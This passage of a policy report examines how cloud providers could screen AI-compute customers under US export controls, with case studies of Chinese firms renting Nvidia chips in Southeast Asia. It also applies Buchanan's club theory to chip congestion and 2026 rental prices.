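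The due diligence also makes ignorance a poor defense for a provider that avoids asking about owners. Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to promptly reassess their customer checks, contracts and exposure to enforcement.

Chip sellers have had some practice with this. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the same test of headquarters and ultimate parent already applied to chips, under a requirement older than the AI Diffusion Rule. But a cloud provider may have many more customers than a chip seller, and those customers' owners can change during a rental.

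BIS has had less success with a stricter ownership test. The Entity List names companies one by one, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under another name and keep buying through it until BIS listed the subsidiary as well. In September 2025, BIS issued the "Affiliates Rule", which extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own at least 50%. For example, if two listed companies each own 30% of a third, the third is restricted too. Exporters would have had to trace the owners of buyers whose names appear on no list. If they found a listed owner but didn't know the size of its stake, they would have had to find out or apply for a license.

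The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a US-China trade truce. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. On 19 November 2026, BIS put into force section 744.24, which has its own ownership test.

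This history shows that ownership tests create diplomatic problems. A test that restricts thousands of additional companies at once gives their home government a strong reason to bargain, and the United States was willing to give this one up in return for concessions. Other members of a coalition would want a say before the supplier state bargained away the test that protects their common benefit. The history doesn't show that ownership tests fail, since BIS hardly had time to try this one.

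### What a provider can see without reading the customer's data

A provider knows how many chips a customer uses, which type, for how long and how they are connected, because it sets them up and charges for them. It can measure how much data moves between the chips and how much enters and leaves the data center. It also sees the internet addresses users connect from and knows who pays the bill.

These records reveal much about the kind of work being done. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a service that answers users' questions can run on many small groups of chips that work mostly independently. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognize large-scale training and inference from such patterns, and estimate how much computing each has used, without opening any files.

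Cloud providers cannot learn what data a customer trains on or which tests it runs on its model without looking at its code and data, which contracts usually forbid. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps a customer's work encrypted so that even the provider can't read it. The group hopes the same technology will eventually let a customer prove a particular fact about its work while keeping the rest secret, but this needs more research.

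Providers would probably struggle to check whether a customer qualifies for the exemption for commercial recommender systems. A provider may be able to tell that a customer is training something large, but it would most likely have to inspect the work or take the customer's word that it is a program for ranking videos rather than a language model.

Most of these techniques were meant to show what a customer is doing, because the researchers were worried about dangerous models, but a coalition also needs to know who the work is for. A training run for a Singaporean bank and one for a company in Beijing can look identical from the outside. Internet addresses and data traffic offer hints, but people can route a connection through another country, and a customer may have ordinary reasons to exchange data with China. Payment is sometimes a better clue, for example when a company with little income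 of its own rents 2,000 H100s, which costs $48 million a year at October 2026 prices.

### Shell companies, resellers and divided work

A shell company is legally registered but does little or no business, and people can use one to hide who is behind an account. Identity checks are nearly useless against shell companies because the companies really exist. Ownership checks help if a trustworthy register lists the owners. Egan and Heim thought a US register due to start in January 2024 might help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. Providers can also ask for evidence of staff, products and revenue, which is harder to fake than a certificate. Since few customers rent this much compute, Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could also make spot checks.

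A provider that sells through a reseller may know the reseller thoroughly and still not know who uses the chips. The provider can require the reseller by contract to screen its own customers and open its records to inspection. Each additional reseller weakens this check, because the provider depends on the honesty and competence of a company that earns money from every sale. Companies that buy chips can raise the same doubts as those that rent them. Johnson cites reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed may have gone to China.

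Customers can also divide their work so that no account is large enough to attract attention. A provider can notice this fairly easily among its own accounts, since providers already look for customers who open several accounts to get around the terms of service. Detecting it across providers requires them to share information, and competitors that exchange customer lists may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest legal guidance or a statute to allow the sharing, along with private set intersection, a technique that lets two providers find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. Two shell companies with different names would not match, so the providers would also have to compare their customers' owners.

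### What a good screening system would still miss

Suppose that the providers in a coalition have 10,000 large customers, and that 100 of them secretly work for outsiders. The screening system flags 90% of those 100, but it also flags 2% of the 9,900 legitimate customers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outsiders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate customers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
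| **Total** | **288** | **9,712** | **10,000** |

More than two thirds of the flagged customers are legitimate, because the system wrongly flags 2% of legitimate customers, who outnumber outsiders 99 to 1. If only 0.1% of customers were outsiders, the system would catch nine of them and flag about 200 legitimate customers. A provider that closed every flagged account would mostly shut out the coalition's own members.

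A flag should therefore lead to a review. Suppose analysts review all 288 flagged cases and clear 95% of the legitimate customers, but also 5% of the outsiders. About ten legitimate customers then lose access instead of 198, but the number of outsiders who get through rises from ten to 14 or 15. At 40 hours per case, the reviews would take about 11,500 hours, or a year's work for six or seven people.

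The harm from the misses depends on how many chips each missed customer rents. If each of the original ten rents 2,000 H100s, outsiders have 20,000 chips, about 26 times what section 744.24 allows at one data center without a license. That is a serious leak, but without screening the hundred outsiders would have 200,000 chips, and the remaining 20,000 are in separate blocks that would be hard to combine for a single training run. A 90% reduction might well be good enough if the compute is meant as a benefit of membership. It would be much less reassuring if the coalition's purpose were to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, since a single missed customer could train one.

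The 90% would also be hard to maintain. An outsider that one provider rejects can apply to another. If five providers each had an independent 90% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one would let it in is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If providers share their rejections, the outsider loses most of this advantage, so the antitrust question is more important than it first seems.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

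Customers trust cloud companies with their most valuable secrets, and many would object to a provider that inspected their work for a government. Egan and Heim cite the 2016 dispute in which Apple resisted the FBI's demand for help unlocking an iPhone. They reply that screening requires little information beyond what a customer's bank already has and the usage data in the provider's billing records. Heim and colleagues add that European privacy law mainly protects individuals and puts fewer limits on information about companies.

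This is a fair answer for most companies, though the scheme collects the home addresses of their beneficial owners, who are individuals. It is less convincing for governments. If American providers do the screening and report to Washington, the United States learns which of its partners' ministries and companies rent how much computing, and perhaps when they start a large training run. Heim and colleagues admit that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell to foreign public agencies. Screening would be easier to accept if the reports went to an international body, or if they stayed with the provider unless there was a violation.

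Egan and Heim expected screening costs to be low because their threshold would have affected a small number of customers at the largest cloud companies. That reasoning doesn't apply to the November rule, because a fairly small provider can own the 86 Rubin chips that cross its threshold. Screening is still cheap compared with the rentals. At $100 an hour, the 11,500 hours of review in the example cost about $1.2 million, while a single customer with 2,000 H100s pays about $48 million a year. A small provider has fewer customers to spread the cost of lawyers and software across, but it could pay a specialist firm to do the checks, as small banks do.

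The hardest objection to answer is that customers will move to countries with laxer rules. Egan and Heim concede that the United States acting alone could drive some customers away. They would first seek cooperation from allies that have many data centers, and fall back on threatening to withhold chips from countries and companies that refuse to screen customers. In the November rule, BIS makes that threat fairly explicit. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls.

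The threat works only while those countries need American chips. It also does nothing about a member that has the right laws but applies them badly. If providers in four member states catch 90% of hidden outsiders and those in a fifth catch 30%, outsiders will soon learn to apply in the fifth, and the coalition's detection rate will fall toward 30%. A coalition would need a common standard and some way to check that members meet it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes customer checks one part of such a system, alongside a worldwide register of chips, records of each change of owner, and checks on where chips are after they are sold. Inspectors could then compare a provider's customer records with the chips it is known to have. The proposal assumes far more international cooperation than exists today.

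### How screening has worked in banking

The United States has required banks to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the requirement from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across several days or banks to avoid being reported. Congress eventually made this splitting, called structuring, a crime in itself.

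Bank screening is now a large industry. Financial companies spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including about $41 billion in the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, sets common standards and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. Through the Egmont Group, 166 national agencies share intelligence. The results have been modest. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system.

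Cloud providers have some advantages over banks in screening customers. They have far fewer large customers, and each contract is worth enough to justify weeks of investigation. A large training run also takes weeks or months, whereas money can leave an account in seconds, so a provider that discovers an outsider halfway through can still stop the rest of the run. But banks report to an established financial intelligence agency in each country, which can connect suspicious transactions at different banks. Cloud providers have no equivalent, so nobody is in a good position to notice when one customer is behind ten accounts at ten companies.

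The early history of the bank rules is probably the most relevant part for a coalition, because the legal duty had little effect until a bank was fined for ignoring it. A cloud provider's fine would have to be larger than that $500,000 fine from 1985. At October 2026 prices, renting out 2,000 H100s brings in $500,000 in less than four days, and the inflation-adjusted equivalent in less than two weeks. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, which would worry any provider that expected BIS to catch it.

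## The record of exclusion: Chinese firms in data centers abroad

Chinese companies rented American AI chips abroad for years before BIS required anyone to refuse them. The record of those rentals shows how much the companies wanted the chips, how openly they got them, and what alternatives they had if they lost access. It provides little evidence of how well a ban works, because none applied to those rentals.

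### How much Chinese companies rent, and where

No public register lists these rentals. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rentals abroad make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two thirds of this foreign demand falls on Southeast Asia, which would supply roughly 15% of China's computing power.

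Journalists have traced some of the deals. In 2024 a former bitcoin miner, Derek Aw, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for more than 300 H100 servers, which his company put in a data center in Brisbane. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using the servers, NDTV reports. Tencent's contract with the Japanese provider Datasection runs for three years, with optional extensions, according to Webull. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to The Decoder. The last column of the table compares each deal with the November 2026 rule's threshold.

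| Customer | Place or provider | Chips | Status when reported | Multiple of the 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company in Beijing | Brisbane | About 2,400 H100s, at eight per server | Running in 2024 | 3 |
| INF Tech | Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | Installed in October 2025 | 7 |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s | In talks | 21 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 B200s | Under contract | 45 |

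The customers mainly want to train models. But ByteDance also has more than a dozen AI apps, many with users outside China, and probably needs some of its foreign chips to serve those users.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Data carried on hard drives doesn't appear in a provider's network records, so screening for heavy traffic to and from China would not detect it. If the engineers worked inside the data center, they might also fall outside the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, which covers access from a different location. The November rule would still apply, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

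### Why one estimate runs from 32% to 63%

Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, also estimates that 32% of data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together has links to China in the base case, with an upper bound of 63%. Low (2026), in *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, gives more than 45% for Malaysia and Thailand and about 15% for Singapore.

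The base case counts capacity whose owner or tenant is known to have Chinese links. The upper bound adds all capacity with unknown tenants, as if every one of them were Chinese. The gap between the two is 31 percentage points, so Natixis couldn't identify the tenants of nearly a third of the region's capacity. If Chinese links are as common there as in the rest, about 46% of the region's capacity has them. The share could be higher, because tenants hiding Chinese links may be harder to identify.

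The range is so wide partly because 84% of the region's data center capacity, according to Low, is co-location, in which a landlord supplies the building and a tenant brings its own servers. Neither has to disclose who the other is, and the tenant may be renting its servers to somebody else.

Even a precise figure would not measure rented AI compute, because it would count Chinese-owned buildings with American tenants as linked to China and would include ordinary servers that run websites and store files. The estimate is better evidence of how much business the region could lose than of how many AI chips Chinese developers use.

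### What the law allowed at the time

Renting compute abroad and smuggling chips have had very different legal positions, though news reports often treat them as one story. Moving the most advanced AI chips from Malaysia to Shanghai without a license is diversion, which means sending them to a place or user that the rules don't allow. Rules from 2023 also aimed at chips that others acquired abroad on behalf of Chinese firms. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that the license requirement also applies to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm*.

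These rules made it hard for a Chinese company to own the chips anywhere, but not to rent them. In one of the two best-documented cases, a company rented chips in a way that lawyers considered legal. The other case is a much larger business in which rental is hard to separate from alleged diversion.

### INF Tech in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal published its investigation of the Indonesian rental on 12 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025) reproduces the investigation's title. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres then sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304, according to the calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned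 Blackwell GPUs*.

Aivres found Indosat a customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, before Indosat bought the servers. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. Representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, but INF Tech signed the contract. Indosat then bought the servers and installed them in Jakarta.

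INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said foreign customers face the same regulation whether they are American or Chinese. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received their shipments. Critics of such deals argue that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to work with the state, whatever that company does now.

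The chips stayed in Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely, which is why lawyers considered the deal legal. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation* wrongly describes the chips as having "made their way to China". The same article reports that Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That stake would not have triggered the suspended Affiliates Rule, which had a 50% threshold, unless other listed companies held shares too.

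BIS could still argue that Aivres exported the chips "for" INF Tech, because the Chinese company was lined up as a customer before the purchase. BIS's older controls would have covered such an export.

Renting out more than four of the 32 racks would cross the November 2026 threshold, so Indosat would need a license to keep serving INF Tech on this scale. Indosat could easily identify its customer, because the contract was with INF Tech itself. The deal did not depend on a false identity or a hidden owner. It went ahead because it was legal and every company involved made money from it.

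### Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Alibaba

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of how the business worked. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, would commit to being a customer of a company such as Megaspeed. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money, bought Nvidia chips and put them in other companies' data centers, where Alibaba and its own customers could use them remotely. Five people told the Times that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor built by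 the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. Its report, carried in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), puts the total at US$13.3 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars). That total is not all for chips. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that it includes deposits, loans, contract amendments and overlapping transactions, and that Reuters could not establish which deals the companies carried out.

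Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer. One entry from March 2025 records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, under an agreement that runs until March 2028. Speedmatrix's largest purchases came from Aivres, which also supplied Indosat.

| Speedmatrix's orders from Aivres | Price | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
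| 249 GB300 Blackwell modules | $804 million | 17,900 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |

The last column assumes the usual eight chips per H100 or H200 server. It also assumes that each GB300 module is a full rack of 72 chips, because each costs about $3.2 million, close to what Indosat paid per rack. The orders would then total about 70,000 chips, or thirty times as many as INF Tech rented.

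Two matches in the records suggest that Megaspeed bought some of the chips for Alibaba. Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 H200 servers. Another Apex agreement, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), which equals 249 GB300 racks at about 180 petaflops each on 16-bit numbers. They don't prove that Alibaba used the chips, and the documents do not disclose the end users. But the matches do fit the Times's account, in which Alibaba's commitment came before the hardware.

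None of this would amount to smuggling, an allegation that rests on other evidence. Two of the Times's sources said that some chips meant for such data centers went to China illegally. Free Malaysia Today carries a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The internal records that Reuters reviewed show no hardware reaching China. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry began working with customs in November 2026 to determine whether chips that Speedmatrix imported had left the country again.

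Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. US officials describe her as a Chinese intelligence asset. China's government calls the accusations groundless, and Reuters could not verify them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over reports that Alice Huang had a relationship with him and helped smuggle chips. He returned 11 days later. Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations.

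US authorities opened their inquiry in 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. But Speedmatrix ordered the 249 GB300 racks in July. A chipmaker's refusal to sell may have little effect if the customer can order from a server maker instead. Nvidia now says it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres either.

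On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. They are Megaspeed, Apex and Swiftdata in Singapore; Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia; Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary; and PT Megaspeed International. BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) points out that it is an Indonesian company. License applications to supply the seven now face a presumption of denial.

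*Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that a diversion occurred. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous", denies diverting chips and says it will "seek all legal avenues" to defend its rights, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026).

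Providers could easily have identified Apex as Chinese-owned, since its registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases. Finding out whether chips had left Malaysia was much harder, because it required customs records and physical inspections. A coalition that bans rentals to outsiders therefore needs to check hardware as well as customers. It would also need to act faster, because about two years passed between the start of the inquiry and the listings, and all 110 approvals that Reuters reviewed date from 2024 and 2025.

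### What an excluded company can use instead

Denying a company rented chips hurts it only to the extent that its best alternative is worse. Chinese developers have several alternatives, which vary widely in how well they replace training compute.

Chinese-made chips can do the same work, but more slowly. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55% to 75% below an H100. A developer would need two to four of them to replace each H100, and between 12,000 and 21,000 to match INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells. That many chips also need more electricity and networking. The bigger problem in 2026 is supply, because AI developers compete with phone and car companies for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. But Chinese chips will probably improve, and denying Chinese companies foreign chips gives them a stronger reason to pay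 for the improvement.

American chips inside China are the closest replacement, and some arrive legally. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. Approval doesn't guarantee delivery, but if all 400,000 arrived, they would supply about 76 times as much computing power as the Jakarta rental. They would also be safer for the customer than a rental, since no foreign provider could switch them off. Their main disadvantage is that they are a generation behind Blackwell chips, which remain banned. In November 2025 Washington blocked even a slower Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The United States weakened its own exclusion by allowing H200 sales, and a coalition's other members might resent such sales if they had joined for privileged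 access.

Smuggled chips can include the newest models, but they are hard to obtain in bulk. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case, on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Citing court documents, the article describes a 2024 purchase in which the hidden buyer was in Shenzhen and a courier flew the chips from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Other smugglers relabeled chips in warehouses near New York and declared them as "adapters" before sending them to Canada. NDTV reports that smuggling is often difficult and can't meet the demand of China's major AI companies. A large training run needs thousands of matching chips and the equipment to connect them, so chips smuggled a few boxes at a time are a poor replacement for a rented data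 center. The Blackwells reported in Shanghai suggest that some buyers have obtained larger quantities.

*Paid access to a finished model* replaces very little training compute. It may be enough for a company that wants to summarize documents or write software, but a company that wants to build a better model can't freely alter the foreign one or keep a copy. It can train its own model on the foreign model's answers, a technique called distillation, which saves some work but still requires chips. Access can also disappear, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic about exporting two of its models showed.

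Open models are more useful to an excluded developer because anyone can download and keep them. The developer gets a trained model without paying for the training compute, which for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was nearly 31 million H100 hours, worth about $85 million at October 2026 prices. The developer can then adapt the model with far fewer chips, often within the amount that the November rule allows without a license. But competitors can download the same model, so it gives no lead over them, and a developer that wants to train the next one from scratch still needs the chips. Excluded developers also depend on others to keep releasing new models. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have been important sources of them, so tighter limits on compute could also slow the release of open models.

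### Perfect exclusion and costly exclusion

Given these substitutes, no coalition is likely to deny China both remote compute and everything that could replace it. A rule can still make the compute more expensive, slower to obtain and less certain to last. That may be enough to make access a useful benefit of membership, because a state deciding whether to join compares the coalition's offer with what it could get outside.

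Suppose a developer in a member state can train a model in two months on rented American chips, while a developer outside the coalition needs five months on the same number of slower domestic chips. Membership gives the first developer a three-month lead on each new model for as long as the gap between the chips lasts, although exclusion does not stop the outsider from training its own. If domestic chips improve until the outsider needs two and a half months, the lead shrinks to about two weeks, even if the coalition enforces its rules as before.

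Chinese customers already accepted some of these drawbacks when rental was largely legal. They worked through intermediaries, and records show deposits of billions of dollars in Alibaba's case. Investors also worried about the law. Adam Ooi put $5 million into a fund that leased servers in Malaysia to customers in China and elsewhere. He told Huang and Lin (2025, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*) that the fund's promoters had urged speed "before the rules tighten up".

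The November rule should raise these costs considerably. Stan reports that exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports. A company like Indosat would therefore need approval for the chips even before it had a Chinese customer, and then approval for the customer.

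How much this restricts Chinese firms' access to compute depends on how many licenses BIS approves. Garcia Herrero suggests watching US approvals for Chinese tenants, canceled leases, rental rates and Malaysia's server imports. Existing data centers have until 17 February 2027 to get their licenses, and the US-China trade truce ends on 10 January, so Washington may be negotiating with Beijing while BIS decides on the applications. If BIS approves most of them, the license requirement will have done little more than delay Chinese customers.

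## Congestion: how users of a finite pool of chips crowd each other

Members of a coalition may want to keep outsiders off its chips because the outsiders are rivals, or because they use up capacity. The value of that capacity depends on how much one user's work interferes with another's, a problem central to James Buchanan's theory of clubs. With chips, the amount of interference depends heavily on whether anyone can add more of them.

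### The best number of people to share a pool

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), Buchanan wanted to work out the best number of people to share a particular facility. He began by observing that European hotels had more shared bathrooms than American ones, and that rich families owned swimming pools while poorer communities shared them.

Take a swimming pool of fixed size. Every family that joins lowers the others' share of the bill and puts more people in the water. The savings shrink quickly, since a second family halves the bill while a fiftieth lowers it by only 2%. Crowding tends to go the other way: nobody minds a second family, but a fiftieth may have nowhere to swim. The club should keep admitting families until the saving from one more equals the crowding it brings. If the pool costs F, and crowding costs each of n families c(n), then each family's total cost is c(n) + F/n.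 This is lowest where

c′(n) = F/n²

The left side is the extra crowding each family suffers when one more joins, and the right side is what each saves on the bill.

Buchanan also asked how large a pool a club with a given number of members should build. A bigger club wants a bigger pool, and a bigger pool can take more members, so the club has to choose the number of members and the size of the pool together. In the basic model, all members have the same tastes and split the cost equally, which keeps the problem manageable.

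Suppose a pool costs 100 a year (in any currency), split equally among n members, and crowding causes each member a yearly loss equivalent to n in the same currency. Each member then bears a total of n + 100/n a year.

| Members | Crowding cost to each | Each member's share of the pool | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 8 | 8 | 12.5 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 | 8.3 | 20.3 |
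| 20 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The best size for the club is ten members. With eight or twelve, each member pays less than 3% more, so missing the ideal size slightly does little harm.

The club could charge each member a toll instead of capping its membership. An eleventh member would add 1 to the crowding cost of each of the ten existing members, or 10 in total. If everyone pays a toll of 10, applicants have to take that added cost into account. Ten tolls come to 100, which is exactly what the pool costs, so the club needs no other fee.

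At the best size, the toll n × c′(n) always equals F/n, so n tolls add up to F. At other sizes they don't: five members would each pay a toll of 5 and raise only 25, while twenty would each pay 20 and raise 400. That is four times the cost of the pool, so a club of twenty should build a second one. Splitting into two groups of ten would then lower each member's cost from 25 to 20.

### Where chips differ from a swimming pool

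A coalition that owns a data center can usually buy more chips. Suppose it can build as many pools as it likes at 100 each. With n members and K pools, each member bears n/K + 100K/n, which depends only on the number of members per pool. Ten per pool is still best, so the coalition can grow from ten members to a thousand without making anyone worse off, as long as it adds a pool for every ten members. Crowding is a reason to limit membership only if the coalition can't add pools, or if each new pool costs more than the last.

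If the second pool costs 150, for example, twenty members sharing all costs equally would bear 22.5 each. The ten founders bore 20 each before, so they would rather keep the newcomers out unless they paid for the second pool themselves. A shortage of chips therefore makes existing members less willing to admit new ones, even when the coalition has enough money to expand.

A pool of chips has almost no crowding until it is nearly full, and then a great deal, so the example's smooth increase in crowding is also wrong for chips. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, which has one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a job, where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. The average wait is therefore one job length at 50% use, four at 80%, and nineteen at 95%. A pool with thousands of chips has much shorter waits at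 each of these levels, because some job is always about to finish, but its waits also rise steeply as it approaches full use.

Large training runs cause congestion at lower utilization because they need many chips at once. A pool of 10,000 chips that is 60% busy is already too full for a member who needs 5,000. If the pool is completely busy and finishing jobs free 200 chips an hour, gathering 5,000 chips takes 25 hours, and the chips freed first sit idle until the rest are available. This wastes 62,500 chip-hours, worth about $170,000 at the October 2026 rental price of an H100. The operator can use some of this idle time for small jobs that are sure to finish before the training run starts. But once the run starts, it holds half the pool for weeks, leaving the other members only the remaining half.

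Members also differ in how much they use. One state might use 5,000 chips and another 50, so admitting dozens of small states could cause less crowding than admitting one large one. The n in the formula therefore has to measure units of use, not the number of states, and a member that uses as much as five others should pay five tolls.

Congestion also depends on the time of day. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that in March 2026 the AI company Anthropic told its subscribers they would use up their allowances faster on weekdays between 1pm and 7pm GMT. Those hours are afternoon in Europe and morning in America, but 10pm to 4am in Tokyo, so most Japanese users would want the chips at other times.

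The earlier example, in which a 10,000-chip pool had room for six members that each needed 1,500 chips at the busiest time, assumed that all the members were in one time zone. If each member needs only 500 chips at night and half of them are on the other side of the world, the pool has room for ten, because five use 7,500 chips while the other five use 2,500. The best candidate for membership may therefore be a state where it is day when it is night for the other members. This works for chatbots and other services that people use during the day, but not for training runs, which use chips day and night.

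### Chip production as the limit in 2026

Crowding would depend on how easily the coalition could get more chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, concluded in May 2026 that chip production had become the tightest limit on new AI data centers. In 2024 and 2025, the usual limit had been electricity.

Most of the problem lies with a few factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In November 2025 its chief executive said demand was about three times what the company could produce. The production lines for the newest AI chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build. The special memory that AI chips need is also scarce, and it takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Fortune (2026)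 reported in August that companies building Nvidia-based servers had warned customers of price increases, and attributed the increases to the memory makers' bargaining power.

These manufacturers had a fairly good reason to expand slowly. After the pandemic, they built factories to meet orders that turned out to be inflated because worried customers had ordered the same chips twice. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI companies began to buy much more.

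CNAS therefore writes that "current chip allocation is zero-sum". This seems close to right for newly made chips in 2026. It is less true of chips already in data centers, since a member that uses a chip that would otherwise sit idle overnight may take nothing from anyone. It will also become less true as new factories open. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, although the head of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

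CNAS wants Washington to refuse chips to China but continue exporting them to allies, rather than keep them all at home. Most of those exports go to data centers that American companies build abroad, and without these sites, electricity might become the limit again. So even in a chip shortage, a member can reduce crowding if it contributes something else that is scarce, such as a site with power.

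Small users suffer most from the shortage because large companies can outbid them. CNAS worries about academic researchers in particular. Congress gave $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year to the national program that supplies them with computing. The largest cloud companies planned to invest about 23,000 times as much.

### What rental prices show

Customers who rent chips on the open market experience crowding mostly through higher prices, rather than directly as members of a swimming club do. The price works much like the toll in Buchanan's pool. Rental prices are therefore the best available evidence of how crowded the chips were in 2026, provided the prices compared are for similar rentals.

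Rental prices rose steeply for most of the year. The table shows one index, from the marketplace Ornn, for one chip, the B200. The spring prices come from Tunguz (2026), and the later ones come from *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

| 2026 | B200 price per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| Late April | $4.95 |
| Early September | $6.38 |
| Early December | $8.92 |

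Rents rose even for older chips, which usually get cheaper as better ones appear. Nvidia's finance chief said in May that H100 rents had gone up 20% since the start of the year (Duprey, *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*, 2026). By 22 November they were almost 60% higher than a year earlier (星島日報, *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster that year to "trying to buy drugs".

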